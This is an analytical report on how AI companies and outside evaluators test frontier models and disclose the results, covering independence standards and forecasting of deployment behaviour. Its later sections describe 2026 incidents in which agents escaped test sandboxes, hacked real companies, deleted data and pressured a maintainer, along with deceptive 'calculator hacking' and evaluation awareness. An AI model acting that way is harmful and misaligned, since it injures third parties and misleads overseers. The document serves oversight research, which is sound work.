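Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that companies are sharing more information privately, while their public reporting on the effects of their models remains uneven. New laws and voluntary commitments also increasingly focus on private disclosure. Private disclosure makes sense for details that could help an attacker, but it leaves the public relying on regulators' judgement as well as the company's.

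Companies can also change the commitments against which readers judge a result. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments in their safety frameworks without a clear justification. Such a change may be reasonable, for example if experience shows that a test doesn't work, but outsiders can't easily tell without a record of what changed and why. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies changes that developers made to these frameworks without disclosing them.

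### Results published at a cost

Companies also publish some findings that make them look bad. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its contractor filters in August. Critics, regulators and competitors can use such admissions against the companies, so the ten-test example above is too harsh a description of these two.

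The number 19 is hard to interpret by itself. It depends on how many tasks the agents did, how closely OpenAI watched them and what it counted as misbehaviour. A company that searched less would have fewer cases to publish, so ranking companies by the number of admitted failures would penalise the ones that search hardest. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later.

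The failures a company admits also don't show how many others there are. Readers can estimate this by checking how many of the problems that outsiders discover independently the company had already published. If it had published eight out of ten, it has probably published most problems of that kind, but if it had published only one, its admissions are probably a small part of the total. This method is less useful for problems outsiders are unlikely to find, such as those inside the company's own systems.

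Holding back a model is a bigger sacrifice for a company than admitting a fault. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it failed the company's own safety tests. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

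The Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect its decisions. Outsiders who see only reports on released models can't tell whether the company would have released them regardless of the results. Here, at least one bad result was enough to stop a launch, while OpenAI's competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. The decision also shows that a propensity evaluation can catch a serious problem despite the difficulties with evaluation awareness.

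OpenAI may also have benefited from shelving the model. Public concern about AI risk was high that autumn, and the decision made the company look responsible and avoided an embarrassing incident that a release could have caused. These benefits make the decision weaker evidence of the company's priorities, but they hardly affect the conclusion that a failed test can stop a launch.

Outsiders can't tell where the limit is from one shelved model, because they don't know how much worse GPT-6.1 was than the models OpenAI has released. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A reader would want to know whether the company guided Astra's training with the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, because that would make better scores on those tests less informative.

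### The resignation of David Robinson

The strongest recent criticism from someone who worked on the reports came from David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He resigned and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3, a few days after the Astra decision. He had been at the company for three and a half years and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework.

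Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing as an example. He thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. In a radio interview, he said that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

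He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, so his account suggests haste more than concealment. Haste can still make a report less reliable, because rushed testers may elicit less of a model's ability or fail to follow up on an odd result. Readers couldn't tell this from the scores. It would help if companies met two of STREAM's criteria by reporting how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

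OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The Astra decision partly supports that last claim. The other measures could reduce the harm from a mistake, but they don't address the complaint that launches leave too little time for care.

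Robinson knew the process from the inside, so his criticism is more informative than an outsider's suspicion, but it is still one person's judgement. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that some critics online suggested people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they own and have sold. These critics argued that speaking out is easy for someone who no longer needs the money. Robinson's finances affect how much courage he needed to speak out, but have little bearing on whether he was right about the launches.

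Other employees may find it harder to tell outsiders what a report leaves out. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had fired them because they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he thought that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the case, and that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal.

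## How independent the outside evaluators are

Outside testing is one remedy when readers can't tell what a company left out of its report. This is called third-party evaluation, as opposed to first-party evaluation by the developer, and is done by bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outsiders a larger role, but Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about how independent the field is in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

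### What an outsider can add

An outside evaluator usually has less to gain from a good result than the developer does. It can use tests the developer has never seen, so the developer can't have trained on them or used them to choose between versions of the model. It can also repeat the developer's tests and catch mistakes in how they were set up. Outsiders sometimes find faults by attacking a system directly. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers attacked the systems each company uses to monitor its AI agents and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

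A second evaluation is most useful when it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. The weak test described earlier lowered a reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 14%. If the model also passes an outside evaluator's test that is just as weak but whose errors are independent of the first test's, the estimate falls to 9%. If the outside evaluator only reads the company's results and agrees with them, the evaluator may repeat the company's mistakes, and the estimate could stay at 14%.

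An outside evaluator's report is also weaker evidence if the company can edit it. Suppose the evaluator uses a strict test that only 5% of unsafe models pass, so that a favourable report lowers the risk that a model is unsafe to about 1%. If the company can edit half of the unfavourable reports into favourable ones, a favourable report lowers that risk only to 12%.

If a company can block a report but not edit it, favourable reports keep their value, but readers learn almost nothing from the absence of a report. Suppose the outsider tests one model in ten and the company blocks every unfavourable report. A model without a report then has about a 22% chance of being unsafe, barely above the original 20%, because readers can't distinguish the few models whose reports were blocked from the many that no outsider tested.

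### METR's tests before release

METR had no right to publish its early work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect the models' release.

In 2025, METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 but disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

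Its 2026 work with Anthropic ranged from quick tests to a long investigation inside the company.

| Subject | METR's access | What Anthropic supplied | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | API access | A small amount of extra information | Not stated in METR's summary |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days of API access | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's draft |
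| Mythos 5.2 (November) | API access to a snapshot of the model | A questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's draft |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks of investigation | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private risk report | Could black out non-public information |

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit. Independence doesn't solve this saturation problem, which the companies also have with their own biology tests. Five months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

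METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model had misread some nuanced instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task, and past trends and additional information from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a tentative view, but METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

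For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including the 212 benchmark scores. It supplemented these with three tests of its own. Its assessment is closer to an outside review of Anthropic's evidence than to a replication, and an error in Anthropic's scores could have misled both organisations. METR also used a source it could not disclose.

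Even METR's own tests may not have been new to the model. Mythos 5.1 did much better than earlier models on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular public competition in AI research engineering. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had specifically optimised the model's training for similar tasks. If so, the test overstated the model's general research ability, which is a safer error than understating it.

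METR did this work under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit, and signed off on the final text. METR could therefore refuse wording it disagreed with, but readers can't see what changed from the first draft.

The version in Anthropic's system card does include one of METR's disagreements with the company. Anthropic's staff had reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive on average, and METR suspected that this was an overestimate. But this criticism makes AI look less useful for research, which suited Anthropic's conclusion that its threshold for automated AI research had not been reached. Its inclusion is therefore weak evidence of whether a less convenient criticism would be included.

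An outside evaluator named in a system card has not necessarily endorsed the company's decision. METR said that it wasn't verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on the same terms, METR (2026) added that it hadn't tried to assess the model's alignment.

Outside results can also be out of date when they are published. METR (2026) published its summary for Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations dated from September 23. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and referred readers to its longer investigation for the broader picture.

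Evaluators who can only send prompts to a model can't answer some questions about it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it listed assertions from OpenAI that its conclusion depended on, including that OpenAI hadn't trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information and that nobody had artificially suppressed its capabilities. Publishing the list is good practice because it shows readers which parts of an outside assessment depend on the developer's word.

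### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

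The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, while most research is messier.

Access to Anthropic's private documents revealed a difference between the public and unpublished versions of its August risk report, which no test of the model could have found. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators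 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out uncertainty that mattered, because Anthropic's own policy treats acceleration as dramatic once it reaches a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

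Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say when its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

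Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she wasn't on the project and didn't see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also notes that the reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI were redacted, so she has no more access to them than any other reader.

The longer investigation was better informed than the ten-day assessments, but the public can check less of it. Readers who trust METR should give it much more weight, but those who don't will gain little from it, because the best evidence is in documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

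### Money and future access

METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier model developers. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and government sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A company therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee. But METR uses significant amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates, and a company could withhold that access or decline to invite METR back.

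In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. No evaluator of a closed model can be fully independent operationally, because it needs the developer's cooperation to do its work.

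Some evidence suggests that this hasn't silenced METR. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May and received much deeper access that autumn. In November, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published a finding that the company may have crossed a warning threshold. This is decent evidence about one evaluator and one company, but it doesn't show whether METR toned down or left out other criticisms, or how a smaller organisation with fewer donors would behave.

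Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including certain equity stakes. A checklist covers, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

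Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules leave large gaps. His clearest example is the word "simultaneously", which lets someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist question required. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please a prospective employer, and a stricter rule would have taken that person off the project.

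AEF-1 also bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the company's competitors from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but could still do the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

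His other objections concern relatives and colleagues, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access. He imagines a man who evaluates his sister's AI company while she is offering him a much better-paid job. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluator, has invested in her company. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

People involved in the forum had responded to his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, but that was before he made his detailed criticisms, so it doesn't answer them. The standard does describe its conditions as a minimum, and an honest evaluator could disclose the sister and the job offer under the general duty to report conflicts. Banning anyone with recent ties could also leave too few qualified testers, because the field is small and many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned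 to do so at the companies that build them. But asking testers about their last four years of employment wouldn't shrink the field.

An evaluator's dependence on the company for future access is harder to fix, because disclosing it doesn't change who owns the model. The evaluator would need a right to future access that didn't depend on the company's goodwill.

### Government testers

Government institutes don't need fees or donations from industry, and they can run the same test on several developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a practice network they try to break into through a 32-step attack. *How good is Mythos?* compares the results. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. The later Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed almost exactly the same number of steps on average.

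The institute also plots each model's progress against the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was allowed to use, so readers can see how much a larger budget helps. Performance on the range varies considerably with the budget, and older results are hard to compare because the institute used fewer attempts or tokens.

Some government results reach the public through company reports. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic presents the institute's cyber range tests alongside five capability evaluations of its own. In such reports, the company decides how to summarise the institute's findings and how much space to give them. The institute can also publish independently, as it did after its own test of Mythos 5 affected real people in July.

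Public funding removes one conflict of interest but not others, since a government may want AI companies to invest in its country or may want to use the models itself. The outside evaluators also have ties to each other. The UK institute is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR has a contract to assist the European AI Office. These ties are no reason to doubt a particular result, but they make agreement between METR and a government body a little less informative than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

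### Whether companies act on the findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that outside evaluators' findings change what companies do. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

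Casper and his colleagues classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of the 179 that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

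The 86% figure doesn't show that companies ignored those findings. The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company would count as not responding if it fixed the problem quietly, already had a fix under way, or published the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies fixed 70% of the problems but publicly credited the evaluator for only a fifth of those fixes, 14% of the findings would have a documented response, the same share the study found.

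Companies may also have good reasons for silence. Describing how they closed a security hole can help attackers find similar ones. Some findings may be wrong, and a company that investigated and rejected one would have nothing to fix. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

But the same figures are compatible with companies fixing very little. Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is already a problem for readers of evaluation reports. A company that lists outside testing among its precautions should be able to say what the testers found and what it changed. It doesn't have to reveal an exploit, and it could briefly explain why it rejected a finding.

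### Audit cards and graded audits

Some of these problems would be easier to judge if every outside report stated its terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary with six kinds of information:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time and other resources they had
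- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work and how readers can seek corrections

Evaluators would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They could black out confidential details or add the information to an existing report instead of publishing a separate card.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outsiders from 2023 to 2025, giving up to 2 points for each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated and 1.15 for describing how, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and 0.15 for their selection and payment. Only three reports, all by developers, included any information on selection and payment. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on this item, although readers most need this information when an evaluator claims to be independent.

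Two government reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, scored about 1.25 overall, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for METR's three reports. Google's own paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, at 1.44. The scores reflect only how much a report discloses, so a thorough account of a poor test could score higher than a brief account of a good one. In the notes on independence attached to its autumn 2026 summaries, METR disclosed some of the missing information, including the lack of payment and Anthropic's right to edit.

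*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) more ambitiously proposes auditing whole companies. Outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information would check a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence it can support.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
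|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider assessment that takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
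| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By these descriptions, METR's quick tests resemble AAL-1. Its longer investigation had some features of AAL-2 but covered only one kind of risk. A label like this would help readers who see "independently evaluated" and don't know whether the evaluator spent ten days with an API or three months with internal documents.

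Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between a company and an auditor. Standard terms would keep companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency. Companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Each audit would state the conditions under which its findings hold and would expire when those conditions changed, so that nobody could cite an old audit as evidence about a model that had since changed substantially.

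*Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if audits became standard, though authorship doesn't imply that they endorse every claim. The Belfer study, the audit card proposal and the auditing proposal all agree that outside evaluation needs firmer rules, but these are not three independent opinions because Casper is an author of all three works.

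Before she wrote about METR's findings at Anthropic, Cotra had worried that talk of auditing was premature. Auditors need definite claims to check, and she argued that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Even an auditor with full access couldn't check the CB-2 decision against its threshold, because Anthropic hasn't fully specified that threshold. But Anthropic had committed to a number for acceleration, so METR could compare the company's private estimate with that number and tell the public how close the two were.

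## Whether test results predicted behaviour in use

METR could check Anthropic's claim about acceleration because the company had given a number. Once a model is in use, researchers can apply a stricter check, predictive validity, which is whether the test results predicted the model's behaviour. A test can fail this check even if it covers its subject well and agrees with other tests.

To make the check fair, a company would state before release how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour in ordinary use. After release, it would count the cases with the same scorer. One simple measure of the error is

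error factor = the larger of (forecast ÷ observed) and (observed ÷ forecast)

If a company forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, the error factor is 3 whether it observes 30 cases or about 3.3. Underestimates put users at risk, but if only underestimates counted, a company could get a perfect record by always forecasting very high rates. A full score would also count misbehaviour that nobody thought to forecast, and would compare the forecasts with the simple assumption that the new model will behave like the last one.

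Evaluation reports seldom forecast how a model will behave in use. For example, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding prompts in testing, but readers can't work out from this how often users will get harmful help.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has scored some of its own forecasts in roughly this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used deployment simulation, which replays real ChatGPT conversations with the next model writing the reply. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that breaks the rules or deceiving the user about tools, and after release it checked the new model's real conversations for the same things. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

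When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards. The replays got the direction right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. This comparison covers only nine kinds of content over a few releases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But it is direct evidence that a standard published safety test may provide very little information about whether a new model will behave better or worse in use.

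The forecast rates were also informative, though less so than they first appear. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of that may reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, and no more accurate on average. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where rates stayed about the same, and a company can't know in advance which categories will change.

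The largest error was an underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate forecast from the replays for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, higher by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

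The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated the method after the model's release. The results are therefore a good test of the method, but not quite a record of pre-launch forecasts.

Replays largely avoid evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of that for real conversations.

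Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

The method provides little evidence about catastrophic risks, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The scored forecasts covered only single replies in a chat and left out business customers and coding agents. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and other systems. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model simulated those systems, and a judge model could hardly distinguish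 the results from real ones. This result is promising, but the most serious known misbehaviour of 2026 came from agents that had worked for many hours on tasks nobody had replayed.

### What the reports had said before the 2026 incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, one agent reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth.

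All four happened during exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The outcomes, as Anthropic described them in September, were:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real security company's database.
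- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company had warned of both in earlier system cards, which described milder cases. Fable 5, for example, had persuaded itself to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. In April, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported similar behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview, and noted that the final version seemed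 to behave better.

But Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this serious. It had also never tested the situation that produced it, a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Readers of the earlier cards could learn that Claude sometimes cut corners, but had little reason to expect it to attack real companies.

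One warning sign did appear in the tests, but Anthropic discounted it. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. A larger test might have shown that the gap was real.

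Anthropic also had direct evidence of the behaviour in its own files. The intrusions took place during its routine pre-release evaluations, but nobody noticed them at the time. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter that one from April went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident with Opus 4.6 wasn't found until August. The tests had been set up to measure hacking skill, and their scores didn't show whose systems the model had hacked.

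Monitoring how staff use a model can reveal behaviour that short tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards.

Mythos 5 also behaved in a known way but with unexpected severity when the UK AI Security Institute tested it in July. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Internet access was deliberate in this test, so no false statement about it misled the model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber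 test* reports that the model reasoned at one point that the website hosting the project was probably real.

The institute had also made a wrong prediction. Cyber Daily reports that its testers thought a model with alignment training wouldn't need to be told to leave real people alone. They had also set the task up incorrectly, with no apparent solution. Neither they nor Anthropic's auditors had deliberately tested what a model does when honest work can't succeed.

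OpenAI's 19 published agent cases are harder to score, because a reader would first need to match each one with the report on the model involved. Calculator hacking is a clearer case, because OpenAI wasn't tracking it when it first appeared, with GPT-5.1, so its tests had not covered it. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is fairly common, and it is mild compared with the break-in at Hugging Face.

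### Replaying the incidents

One explanation for the UK incident is that Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have prevented the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK institute, using simulated tools so that no action could reach the real internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

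With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. A direct instruction in the summary not to attack was much more effective, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. For some of them, the result depended on the wording of the question. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about the same situations in which it behaved badly. These results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of what it will do as an agent.

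Anthropic obtained a similar result when it replayed its own Mythos 5 incident. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. In July, Anthropic said this was the behaviour it most wanted to see, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. When Anthropic later reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

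Both organisations went on to build new simulated tests of the same behaviour. Their results overlap for four models.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider in the UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 did worst on both tests, which is some evidence that they measure something real. The rates are much less dependable. For Mythos 5.1, they differ by a factor of about 100, partly because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. Neither rate is a forecast of how often the model would behave this way in use. Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions.

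A low rate can also have several explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the UK test, but it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reasons, so it might try where an attack is easier. The newer Claude models usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or not allowed. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to mention that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

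High rates are ambiguous too. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. In Anthropic's test, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in every run with severe harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing such results for that reason, because Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

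### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In its August risk report, it raised its broader estimate of misalignment risk to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

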